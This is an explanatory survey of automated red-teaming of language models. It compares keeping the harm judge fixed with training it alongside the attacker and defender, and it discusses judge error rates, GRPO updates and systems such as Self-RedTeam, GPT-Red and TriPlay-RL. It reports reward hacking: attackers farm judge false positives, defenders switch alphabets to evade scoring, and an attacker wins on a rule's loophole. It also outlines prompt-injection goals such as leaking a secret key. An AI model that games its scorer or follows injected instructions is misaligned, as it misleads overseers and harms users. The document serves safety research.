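# Training the Harm Judge Alongside Attacker and Defender in Red-Teaming Loops

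## The attacker, the defender and the judge

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system so that its makers find the weak points before anyone else does. With language models, this mostly means writing inputs that get a model to produce something it should refuse to, such as abuse, private data or instructions for a crime. Doing this by hand is slow and expensive. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, showed that another language model could do much of it, and automated red-teaming has grown from there. In the usual setup, an attacker model writes the inputs, a defender model (the one the developer wants to make safer) answers them, and a judge model scores each answer for harm.

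The attacker and defender both learn from the judge's scores. If the judge marks a harmless answer as harmful, the attacker learns to elicit more answers like it. If the judge passes a harmful answer, the defender learns to give more of them. Judges make both mistakes fairly often, so training meant to make the defender safer also rewards both models for finding the judge's errors. Developers can keep the judge fixed while the other two models train, train it alongside them, or pause between rounds to repair it.

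### One turn of the loop

The example here is a Microsoft loop that *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Each exchange starts from a seed, a plainly worded harmful request from a public collection. The attacker receives the seed and a description of an attack strategy, then rewrites the seed into a prompt that might get past the defender. The defender answers. In the multi-turn version, the attacker reads the answer and tries again, up to a set number of turns, and the exchange stops early if an answer scores above 0.9.

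The judge in this case is GPT-4.1 working from a written rubric. It scores how far the defender's answer fulfils the harmful request, from 0 to 1. That score is the attacker's main reward, and the defender's reward is one minus the score. The training algorithm then adjusts one player's weights to make its high-reward outputs more likely, while the other player stays frozen. After a fixed number of steps, it freezes the first player and trains the other.

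If that were the whole setup, the defender could win by refusing everything. Its training batches therefore also contain harmless requests, on which the judge scores helpfulness instead. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and every loop of this kind needs some guard against it.

In symbols, let x be the attacker's prompt, y the defender's answer, and r(x, y) the judge's score, where a high score means harm. Let π_A and π_D stand for the two players, each a probability distribution over the text it writes. The game is then

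$$\max_{\pi_A}\;\min_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

The attacker chooses prompts that raise the average score, and the defender chooses answers that lower it. This game is zero-sum, because whatever one side gains the other loses. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same objective with the sign reversed, so a high score indicates safety.

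That expression includes r but not actual harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two, using J for the judge and s for an "oracle" that would tell whether an answer really is undesirable. People who run red-teaming exercises generally have no direct access to s, and the closest substitute is an expert who checks the answer against a written policy. Training therefore uses r, even though people want to draw conclusions about s. The two can differ in ordinary cases. Under the Microsoft rubric, an answer earns the attacker some reward if it is on topic and either harmful or detailed, so a thorough, on-topic answer can be rewarded even if it is harmless.

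### How verdicts become weight updates

Several recent loops, Microsoft's included, use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. For a single request the model writes a group of outputs. The judge scores each one, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

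Here r_i is the reward of the i-th output, μ is the group's average reward, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are. The update makes that output more likely if the result, called the advantage, is positive and less likely if it is negative. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A penalty term keeps the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself.

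Suppose the attacker writes eight prompts for one seed and the judge gives each a yes-or-no verdict. If two prompts succeed, each gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures get −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets +2.65. If all eight verdicts agree, the spread is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues then set the advantage to zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that group.

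A mistaken verdict changes the weights as much as a correct one would, because the formula uses only r. The effect is largest when successes are rare. Once a defender refuses nearly everything, one mistaken "harmful" verdict in a group of eight produces the largest advantage possible for a group of that size. Graded scores don't prevent this, because dividing by a small spread magnifies small differences too.

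### Counting the judge's mistakes

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four public judges on 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful and half harmless. One of the four was the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Its error rates on that sample work out to these counts:

| | Judge marks "harmful" | Judge marks "safe" |
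|---|---|---|
| People say harmful (50) | 44 true positives | 6 false negatives |
| People say harmless (50) | 11 false positives | 39 true negatives |

A false positive is a harmless answer that the judge marks as harmful. There were 11, for a false positive rate of 22%. A false negative is a harmful answer that the judge marks as safe. There were 6, or 12% of the harmful answers. Precision is the share of answers marked harmful that are harmful, here 44 out of 55, or 80%. The attack success rate, the main result in most red-teaming papers, is the share of attempts whose output the judge marks as harmful. In this sample it would be 55%, while the true rate is 50%.

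That looks tolerable, but precision depends on how much harm there is to find. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation. If α is the true rate of success, then

$$\text{expected attack success rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches (88% here) and FPR is the false positive rate. Now keep the same judge and let the defender improve until only 5% of its answers are harmful. The judge still flags about 25% of them, and its precision drops to about 17%. At a true rate of 1%, precision is below 4%. Nobody has exploited anything in this example, and the judge has not changed. The defender simply got better, and the errors came to outnumber the real hits. (The calculation assumes that the error rates hold still. A defender that improves by refusing outright may be easier to judge, in which case the fall is gentler.)

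*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges against human labels, corrects the reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This removes the false positives but doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed.

Attack success rates can also mislead, because many papers count a request as broken if any one of many attempts works. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. False positives accumulate in the same way, so a judge that rarely mislabels a single answer as harmful can easily do so at least once in several hundred.

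A judge's error rates also change with the text it reads. Eiras and colleagues had a language model retell the same answers in the style of a story. A human annotator's labels for the retold versions completely matched those for the originals, but the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 12% to 36%. This is an example of distribution shift, in which a judge sees a different kind of text from what its developers trained or tested it on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes three sources of this shift. Attacks distort the form of the answers, different defenders write differently, and some topics are harder to judge than others (subtle propaganda, for instance, compared with explicit violence). A loop that trains both attacker and defender constantly produces the first two kinds of shift.

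Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing what the score is meant to measure. It can happen without intent or access to the judge's internals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the example of a sampling attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, looking for an answer the judge marks as harmful, and collects false positives because it makes so many attempts. Defenders can also hack the reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a rule that gives the defender no reward when the request is in English but more than 30% of the letters in its answer are non-Latin, because switching languages was an easy way around the scorer.

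### Three jobs for a judge

A judge can supply the reward during training, block harmful exchanges in a deployed product as they happen, or grade the finished model. Eiras and colleagues list much the same three uses. The same classifier is often used for more than one of them, though their demands differ considerably.

The judge supplies the reward used to train the attacker and the defender, so each training step can move both towards outputs that the judge scores wrongly. A product filter also faces outside attackers, but most of its traffic is ordinary, and each false positive turns away a legitimate customer. When a new attack starts circulating, the obvious response is to update the filter quickly.

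Grading is different, because a grader is only useful for comparison if its errors stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case with two equally unsafe systems (a true attack success rate of 50% each) and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Because the mix of errors differs between the systems, the measured attack success rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other. If the grader changes between two rounds of training, a similar false difference can look like progress unless someone rescores the earlier rounds. So an update that fixes a newly found weakness may be clearly right for the filter, debatable for the judge that supplies reward, and harmful for the grader. Bullwinkel and colleagues separate the last two roles, using GPT-4.1 to supply the reward and the HarmBench classifier, among others, to grade the result. A separate judge that only checks results and never supplies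 reward is an audit judge.

### What "updating" can mean

People who recommend updating the judge may have quite different operations in mind.

- New instructions. A judge like GPT-4.1 works from a written rubric, and a developer can rewrite the rubric without touching the weights.
- A new threshold. Many judges give a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which an answer counts as harmful. Perez and colleagues point out the trade: a lower cut-off misses less harm and raises more false alarms. If the scores do not separate harmful from harmless answers in the first place, no cut-off will help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* took a judge called JailJudge and measured how often it scored a harmful answer above a harmless one, on one defender's answers to several attacks. The result ranged from 48% to 64%, where guessing gives 50%.
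- Fine-tuning, which continues training the existing weights on newly labelled examples. *DeepSeekMath* did this with the model that scored its mathematics answers, on the reasoning that an old scorer may not be good enough for a policy that has moved on. Each new batch of training data included 10% of older data. The labels there came from a rule that checks whether an answer is correct. Harm has no such rule.
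- Retraining from scratch on old and new examples together, which costs more but does not start from the old judge's weights.
- Replacement by another model. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran their training once with a judge called WildGuard and once with the newer Qwen3Guard.

Hand-written checks, like the one for switching languages, work around the judge's errors without changing the judge. Most of these operations need a source for the correct verdict when the judge is wrong. If that verdict comes from people, rules or models that the loop does not train, it is an outside label.

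### From one trained player to two

In the 2022 work, only the attacker learned. Perez and colleagues aimed it at a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a much smaller classifier, trained to recognise offensive replies, as the judge. Prompting a model for questions produced half a million, of which 3.7% drew a reply that the classifier marked as offensive. Reinforcement learning on the classifier's score raised the figure above 40%. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. In the same paper, they suggest training the attacker and the target jointly, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them.

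*MART* (2023) did something close to this, updating both models over several rounds. Its results were an early warning that a judge can overstate progress. The rate of violations fell by 84.7% according to a reward model, but by only 53.7% according to people. A reward model gives answers a numerical score for use in training, and a harm judge is one kind. The gap may mean that training exploited the reward model's weak spots, or that the reward model was too lenient from the start. The two figures alone are not enough to tell which.

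Other work in the same period focused on attackers alone. *Active Attacks* (2025) periodically hardens the defender so that the attacker has to find different attacks. Its baseline, which it calls "passive attacks", keeps both the defender and the classifier fixed. By September 2026, *ACEA* (2026), which proposes an arena for matching attackers with defenders, could list five methods that train both together by reinforcement learning. These include Microsoft's method and *CHASE* (2026), whose defender refused no standard harmless queries but became over-cautious about fiction and role-play, the framings that jailbreaks most often use.

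Developers who train both attacker and defender have handled the judge in three ways. The first is a fixed judge, whose weights and instructions do not change while the players train. Liu and colleagues use one, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) trains an attacker against many defenders, with success defined in advance for each scenario. The second is a co-trained judge, updated in the same loop on data the loop produces. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains attacker, defender and judge in turn. The third is staged repair, in which developers collect the judge's errors, retrain it, and only then return to training the defender. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reward model.

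## The case for keeping the judge fixed

The attacker and the defender already face an opponent that keeps changing. If the judge changes too, an attack that earned a reward last week may earn nothing this week, even if the defender responds in exactly the same way. Fixing the judge removes this source of variation. The attacker and defender may still exploit the judge's errors, but those errors stay the same, so a developer who finds one can reproduce it later.

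A fixed judge also keeps scores from different rounds comparable, at least in the sense that one standard produced them all. OpenAI, for instance, tested attackers from each stage of a training run against defenders from earlier and later stages, and found that later attackers were almost uniformly better at breaking all of the defenders. Such a comparison means little if the judge changes from one attacker to the next.

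A fixed judge is also cheaper to validate. A developer can pay people to label a sample of answers and use the labels to measure the judge's error rates. Those rates can still change during the run, but only because the text being judged changes, so a careful developer would label a second sample from late in training. The attacker and defender can influence what a fixed judge reads, but they can't influence its weights, as they can with a co-trained judge.

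Most developers who use a fixed judge take a classifier off the shelf and don't argue for keeping it fixed. Liu and colleagues come closest, because they defend their results against the charge that the attacker and defender only learned to score well with the judge. OpenAI argues for strict checks on what counts as a valid attack, which supports adding safeguards around the judge rather than keeping it fixed. Chouldechova and colleagues explain why a changing grader spoils comparisons, but their subject is measurement, and a developer could accept their argument and still retrain the judge that supplies reward.

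### One model in both roles

In Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. A run takes roughly two to four hours on four H200 GPUs.

The seeds are 26,000 plainly worded prompts from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half are harmful requests, and the other half look similar but are harmless. The model, acting as attacker, rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. Attacker and defender each reason in private before writing, and the defender sees only the prompt.

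WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, then supplies three yes-or-no labels: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains or loses an amount h for the harmlessness of its answer, and an amount f for refusing (or not refusing) at the right time. Counting every refusal as harmless, its rewards are:

| WildGuard's label for the prompt | Defender refuses | Defender answers harmlessly | Defender answers harmfully |
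|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
| Harmless | h − f | h + f | −h + f |

The attacker gets the defender's rewards with the sign reversed. On a harmless seed, the attacker therefore does better if the defender refuses, which discourages the defender from refusing everything. Separately, both roles get a smaller reward for keeping their reasoning and answer in the right format, and the attacker gets another if its rewritten prompt keeps the seed's label, harmful or harmless.

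The attacker and defender update the same weights. Because their rewards are opposed, the algorithm compares each role's scores only with other scores from the same role. Liu and colleagues found this step critical. They also found that training on these rewards alone made the model worse at chat. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on a chat benchmark fell from 36.9% to 21.0%, and mixing in ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's answers raised it to 38.1%.

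Training the attacker and defender together through self-play clearly helped. With the defender frozen, 86.3% of the attacker's prompts ended up using a single tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The self-play defender was also about 17% more robust than one trained on a fixed set of attacks. But the judge stayed fixed in all of these runs, so they aren't evidence for or against training it too.

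### "Safe" according to r

Self-RedTeam comes with a theorem. It concerns a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Liu and colleagues score an unsafe answer as −1 and a safe one as 0 or more, and they assume that a plain refusal never scores below 0. Their theorem then states that at an equilibrium, for every prompt x,

$$r\big(x,\pi_D^*(x)\big)\;\ge\;0$$

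The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average score to −1. At an equilibrium the attacker already does at least that well, so the defender's average must already be −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, and because it could gain by changing its strategy alone, the two were not at an equilibrium.

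The argument doesn't refer to actual harm. The theorem limits r, while people want a limit on the oracle's verdict s. If r gives a positive score to a certain kind of subtly harmful answer, a defender can give such answers every time and still satisfy the theorem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the guarantee as safety "as judged by a reward model", but their abstract omits that clause.

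They also say that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one. The theorem also depends on the sizes of h and f. The bottom right cell of the table covers a harmful answer to a prompt that WildGuard labels harmless. Its reward is f − h, which is negative only if h is larger than f. Otherwise, a disguised request can draw out a harmful answer that still counts as "safe" under the theorem, because the judge mislabeled the prompt.

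The guarantee also holds only on average over the defender's possible answers to a prompt, so a defender that answers harmfully once in twenty tries can still have a positive average score. To address this, *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter notion, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best reply to every possible prompt, including prompts that the attacker never sends. Since a refusal scoring at least 0 is always available, an answer scoring below 0 is never a best reply, and the defender gives such answers with probability zero. But the reward still defines "safe", so the stronger theorem, like the weaker one, doesn't protect against blind spots in the judge.

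### Did the defender just learn to please WildGuard?

Liu and colleagues raise this question themselves and offer three lines of evidence against it.

In the first test, Qwen2.5-7B was trained again with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of WildGuard, and WildGuard scored the results. Compared with the run trained on WildGuard, eight of 11 measures improved, one tied, and two got worse, both of them measures of compliance with harmless requests. If training on WildGuard had mostly taught the model to score well with WildGuard, the run trained on it should have looked best in this comparison, but it didn't. However, Qwen3Guard is a newer and more capable judge, which may have outweighed any advantage from training and scoring with the same judge.

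A comparison with the untrained model is more persuasive. After training with Qwen3Guard as the judge, attack success on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak fell from 86.4% to 44.1%, as measured by WildGuard. Quirks specific to Qwen3Guard are unlikely to explain that drop. Errors that both classifiers share could contribute to it, and this test can't detect them.

The second line of evidence uses new attacks and new judges. The HarmBench classifier scored two automated attack methods, PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o scored a multi-turn method called X-Teaming. Attack success fell in all nine combinations of model and attack. For the 7-billion-parameter model, PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. X-Teaming's fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four out of 50 test requests. Neither judge had supplied reward, so this is better evidence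 than the first line. But safety training changes the style of a model's answers, and the HarmBench classifier misses more harm when style changes.

The third line is weaker than it sounds. Liu and colleagues write that four benchmarks use their own predefined labels, with no guard model involved, and that Self-RedTeam improves on all of them. But those labels apply to the prompts, so something still has to decide whether the model's answer was a refusal or was harmful. Their appendix describes sending the answers to a classifier for that. Some results also got worse. On StrongREJECT, one of the four benchmarks, the rate of safe answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

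Wen and colleagues retested the Qwen2.5-7B weights that Liu and colleagues had released, using Qwen3Guard as the judge. Most of the gains remained. But on DAN, one of the four benchmarks and a set of jailbreak prompts from the internet, attack success fell only from 32.7% to 32.3%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. The test settings may also have differed, so the change of judge is only one possible cause of the discrepancy.

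They also ran the HarmBench requests, without any disguise, past GPT-4o. Their own system, MAGIC, trains on Qwen3Guard's scores, and setting the two sets of results side by side gives these attack success rates for versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Defender | Judge: Qwen3Guard | Judge: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam, trained on WildGuard | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC, trained on Qwen3Guard | 1.9% | 13.4% |

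The judges agree on the original model but disagree on the trained ones. If GPT-4o were simply stricter, it should have flagged more of the original model's answers too. Training on either guard model seems to produce answers that Qwen3Guard passes and GPT-4o doesn't, as one would expect if both guard models failed to flag the same kinds of harmful answers. The test setup could also explain the disagreement, since Wen and colleagues ran the GPT-4o tests through a separate toolkit whose settings may have affected trained and untrained models differently. Human labels on the answers where the judges disagree would do much to show which explanation is right.

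GPT-4o measured a safety improvement of about a quarter for Self-RedTeam's defender and about half for MAGIC's, while Qwen3Guard measured 81% and 92%. So training with a fixed judge can make a defender safer even when that judge's scores overstate the improvement.

### Checking what can be checked

OpenAI's approach, published in July 2026, is to ask less of the judge. Its attacker, GPT-Red, started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI describes the training loop in seven steps:

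1. The training program picks an environment (a conversation and a set of files) and one defender.
2. It picks the spot where the attacker may write, usually the output of a single tool, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, revises them, and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. A mixture of ordinary code and language models checks that the attack is legitimate. An illegitimate attack earns a reward of 0.
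5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. Reward functions specific to the environment score both players. The attacker's score depends on reaching its goal, and the defender's on completing the task it started with.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

The fourth step matters most here because it withholds reward from attacks that no real attacker could carry out, even if they work in training. A real attacker might control part of a web page but couldn't rewrite the search tool that fetched it. An attacker in training has no such limits unless somebody imposes them.

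Where possible, code determines the winner. In one family of tasks, the defender must never reveal a PIN or must reply in a set data format, and a short program can check whether it complied. Harmful content can't be checked this way, so for jailbreaks OpenAI uses a rubric that measures how close the answer comes to a maximally harmful one. Two filters protect the rubric. The first rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The second rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation.

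OpenAI also found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on one narrow class of attack, while one trained against many defenders with different strengths learned to probe each for its own weakness. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. Defenders trained in self-play, against an attacker that was also learning, improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against frozen attackers. During a run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another.

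GPT-5.6, a production model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, performed strongly. In a replay of a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. The contest's human-written attacks all failed, although the grader recorded one as a success until a person overturned it. On one difficult class of attack, in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, the share resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. Robustness on that test and several other held-out sets ended between 50% and 89%.

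All of those figures concern prompt injection. They show that a loop with fixed reward functions can scale a long way when success is defined by an event such as a leaked key or a deleted file. It is harder to check whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous, and OpenAI notes that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks. The results therefore support fixed graders in general more than they support a fixed harm judge.

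### A gate before the defender answers

*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check. Qwen3Guard sets the reward at 0 for a safe answer, ½ for a controversial one and 1 for an unsafe one. The attacker draws on a library of known attack techniques. The defender is a small separate model that writes a warning to place before the user's prompt, and the large model that answers never changes.

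When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the attacker on Qwen3Guard's score alone, the reward kept rising while the prompts drifted away from the requests they were supposed to disguise. In one case, the request was for someone's social security number, and the attacker's final prompt contained only rules for formatting a reply, yet Qwen3Guard still gave high scores. They attribute this to overfitting to the evaluator.

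Their fix multiplies the judge's score by a gate:

$$R_A=\mathbb{1}\big[\text{sim}(a,q)>\tau\big]\cdot R_{\text{judge}}(q,y)$$

Here q is the original request, a is the attacker's prompt, y is the answer and τ is a threshold. A language model converts q and a into vectors, and sim measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. If the prompt is too different from the request, the gate is zero and so is the reward, regardless of the judge's score. The gate can reject a prompt before an answer is generated, unlike earlier methods, which compared the request with the answer.

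The gate saves work, but it measures how closely a prompt resembles the request, when what matters is whether the answer serves the request. Zhang and colleagues show that the two are related if answers vary smoothly and roughly linearly with prompts, and they acknowledge that the gate is therefore a proxy and not a guarantee. It can miss a heavily disguised attack that works but looks nothing like the request. It can also pass a prompt that stays close to the request but draws out a harmless answer, which the judge then wrongly marks as harmful.

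There is some sign that the gate did its job. Averaged over several target models, the finished attacker succeeded 92.8% of the time according to Qwen3Guard and 86.3% according to GPT-4.1. For two older attack methods, which had never trained on Qwen3Guard, the gaps were much wider: 58.1% against 37.9% for PAP, and 75.4% against 40.9% for ActorAttack. An attacker that had specialised in fooling Qwen3Guard should show the widest gap of all. (Near the top of the scale there is less room for one, so this isn't conclusive.)

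Zhang and colleagues also compare their defender with TriPlay-RL, which co-trains its judge. Attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time on average against their defender and 19.9% against TriPlay-RL. This gap is not good evidence for fixing the judge, because the two systems differ in almost every other respect and the comparison was scored with Qwen3Guard, which had also been used to train one of them.

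### The same classifier everywhere

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also uses Qwen3Guard and builds on MAGIC's version of the game. It aims to keep attackers from settling into a few habits and defenders from forgetting how to resist old attacks. To vary the attacks, it sorts them into a grid of 12 risk categories by 10 styles and rewards the attacker for filling neglected cells. The attacker declares its own cell, and a simple text-matching rule reads the declaration, so no second language model has to judge it.

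For forgetting, Yu and colleagues keep an archive of successful attacks and replay some of them in each round. Every attack carries a count of successes s and failures n, from which they estimate how dangerous it still is:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+n}$$

A new entry starts with one success, so its estimated success rate is two thirds. The counts fade a little each round because the defender keeps changing, and an attack leaves the archive only when it has more than two trials (in faded counts) and an estimate below 0.45. A fixed judge is convenient here because the counts combine verdicts from different rounds, and changing the judge between rounds would mix two standards. But if the judge wrongly marks a certain kind of harmless answer as harmful, the attack that elicits it enters the archive, and a fixed judge repeats the mistake at every replay. The entry can then leave only after the defender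 abandons that harmless answer.

MAGIC, DACE and Zhang and colleagues' system all train with the same fixed judge, Qwen3Guard, which makes their training methods easier to compare. But any blind spot in Qwen3Guard has affected all three sets of defenders, and another group that grades those defenders with Qwen3Guard will not detect the resulting failures.

### Exploits that nobody foresaw

The main objection to this case is that filters catch only the exploits someone thought to filter for. Bullwinkel and colleagues' rule against switching alphabets blocks one known trick, and Zhang and colleagues' gate addresses a failure that shows up plainly in their training curves, but the next exploit may be less visible.

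Even a judge written in code can be exploited. In one of OpenAI's environments, the defender's instructions prohibited Unicode symbols and pictograms, and a program checked that it obeyed. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese and won, because the defender answered reasonably and the program flagged the characters as forbidden. OpenAI reports that its attackers commonly use such edge cases, and it now uses a collection of them as a test set. If players can find a gap between a rule and its purpose in a few lines of code, a language model that judges harm must have many more.

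A defender of fixed judges can reply that the better checks define a legitimate attack and reject everything else, so they don't need a list of exploits. GPT-Red, for example, is allowed to write in only one designated place, so any exploit that requires writing somewhere else fails, even if nobody had imagined it. The objection also applies to retrained judges, because a judge learns to correct an error only if something outside it supplies the right answer, and there may be no such source for an exploit that nobody has noticed. If an audit of a fixed judge misses an exploit, the exploit will at least still be there for the next audit to find.

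The reply is convincing for prompt injection, where a developer can set the limits of a legitimate attack in advance, but less so for harmful content. Most attacks on a harm judge would stay within such limits, as the trick with the Chinese reply did, because they consist of ordinary text in the expected place. OpenAI's requirement that a jailbreak resemble a plausible conversation is the right kind of broad rule, but something has to decide what is plausible. If another language model makes that decision, the attacker has a second judge to exploit.

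## The case for training all three together

In OpenAI's environment, the attacker that asked for a reply in Chinese won because a program applied its rule to an answer that the program's author had not foreseen. With a fixed judge, a developer has to find each such case and add a check by hand. The alternative is to train the judge inside the loop, so that it can learn from these cases as they arise.

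A rule can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but whether an answer about medicines or door locks is harmful depends on who is asking and on what the answer adds to common knowledge. Tan and colleagues, whose TriPlay-RL is the fullest example of three-way training, say that good guidance depends on context and culture, and they describe their judge as "an evolving approximation rather than a definitive authority on safety". On this view, the judge is never finished, which is a reason to keep training it alongside the attacker and defender.

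The other half of the argument concerns drift, the distribution shift caused by training both players. The HarmBench classifier missed three times as much harm when answers were written as stories, and an attacker can discover storytelling during training without help. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026), which hardens models that read images as well as text, addresses a similar problem, that fixed training signals become outdated as attackers adapt to each new defence. Its method retrains the defender on each round's successful attacks. Three-way training extends this to the judge, because examples that are outdated for the defender are probably outdated for the judge too.

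Outside safety research, *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues) argues that a frozen reward model limits how well the model it trains can perform. Their system trains one model as both "player" and "referee" in a single phase.

In symbols, a co-trained judge solves a new problem in each round t:

$$r_{t+1}=\arg\min_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A^{t},\;y\sim\pi_D^{t}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,\ell\big(r(x,y),\,v(x,y)\big)\,\big]$$

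Here v(x, y) is the label the judge should have given, and ℓ is a penalty for disagreeing with it. The method is attractive because the average runs over what the current attacker and defender write, so the judge trains on the text it will have to score. But v replaces s, the oracle's verdict on whether an answer really is harmful, and the judge can only become as good as v.

Most loops called co-evolution don't train all three models. In DACE, the judge reads the same two instructions in every exchange, one setting out its role and rubric and the other presenting the attack and the answer. Yu and colleagues give their judge a different instruction for harmless seeds, but its standard of harm stays the same from the first round to the last. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an attacker that invents tasks for AI agents and a defender that carries them out. Its algorithm updates both in every iteration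 but does not change the scoring.

### One prompt, three updates

TriPlay-RL starts its attacker, defender and judge as three copies of one base model, a version of Qwen3 with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters. In each round, the attacker trains for 200 steps, then the defender for 50, then the judge for 50. The judge sorts answers into three classes: harmful, refusing, or safe and helpful.

Suppose the base prompt asks how to get into a neighbour's email account. The attacker receives it with a library of known attack techniques, each with a description and an example. It picks one or more techniques, reasons about them, and writes a disguised version of the prompt. The defender in training answers, as do two outside models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a model from the GLM family. If the disguise works on only one of the three, the attacker earns part of the reward for success.

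That reward also includes two similarity terms. One favours prompts that keep the meaning of the base prompt, for the same reason that Zhang and colleagues use a gate. The other penalises prompts that resemble the attacker's other prompts in wording or meaning, so that the attacker doesn't send the same successful template every time.

After 200 steps, the attacker is frozen and the defender trains. It gives several answers to the disguised request. One explains how to break into the account, and the judge labels it harmful, for a reward of −1. Another refuses in a sentence and gets 0. A third declines to help with the break-in but explains how to recover one's own account or report a hijacked one, and gets +1. Training makes the third kind of answer more common. A defender that refuses everything would average 0, so it can earn more by giving safe, useful answers.

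The scale also makes it especially damaging for the judge to mistake a harmful answer for helpful guidance, which might happen when the answer opens with a warning and closes with advice. The reward is then wrong by two points instead of one, and the defender learns to write more answers like it.

In the last phase, the judge reads exchanges like these and writes an explanation followed by its verdict. A panel of outside models also votes on each answer, with safety models voting on whether it is harmful and other models on whether it is useful. Training pushes the judge towards the panel's verdict. If the panel labels the disguised break-in guide harmful, the judge should score such answers correctly from the next round on.

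By then, however, the attacker and defender have trained for 250 steps on the old judge's verdicts. TriPlay-RL keeps the judge fixed within each round, so they can exploit an error for all of those steps before it is corrected.

### The panel behind the judge

Tan and colleagues advertise "near-zero manual annotation", which the panel makes possible. The loop does not train any of the voters named as examples in their published code. The safety examples are existing classifiers (GPT-OSS Safeguard, SEval and Llama Guard), and the helpfulness examples are general models from the Qwen, QwQ and GPT-OSS families.

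So the co-trained judge still depends on a panel of fixed judges. It stands in for the panel using less compute, and it keeps up with the panel's verdicts on new kinds of text. This partly answers the argument about drift. A small judge may fail on a disguise it has never seen, while several larger models may still get it right by voting.

Training the judge on a panel's votes does much less to support the argument that the standard of harm has to evolve. Something in the system would have to supply new standards, and a panel with fixed weights and instructions applies the old ones. When every voter passes a certain kind of harmful answer, the judge learns to pass it too. Voting removes errors that voters make independently, but models often make the same errors. A developer could replace voters or rewrite their instructions as views of harm change, but rewriting a fixed judge's instructions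 between runs would work equally well.

In the ethics statement of their January 2026 preprint, Tan and colleagues write that voting cannot fully remove evaluation errors, that a closed loop may amplify them over successive rounds, and that high-stakes uses need outside validation. For example, if the judge and the panel share an error that rewards the defender, the defender produces more answers that trigger it. Those answers then fill the judge's next training batch, labeled as acceptable.

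### What each model gained

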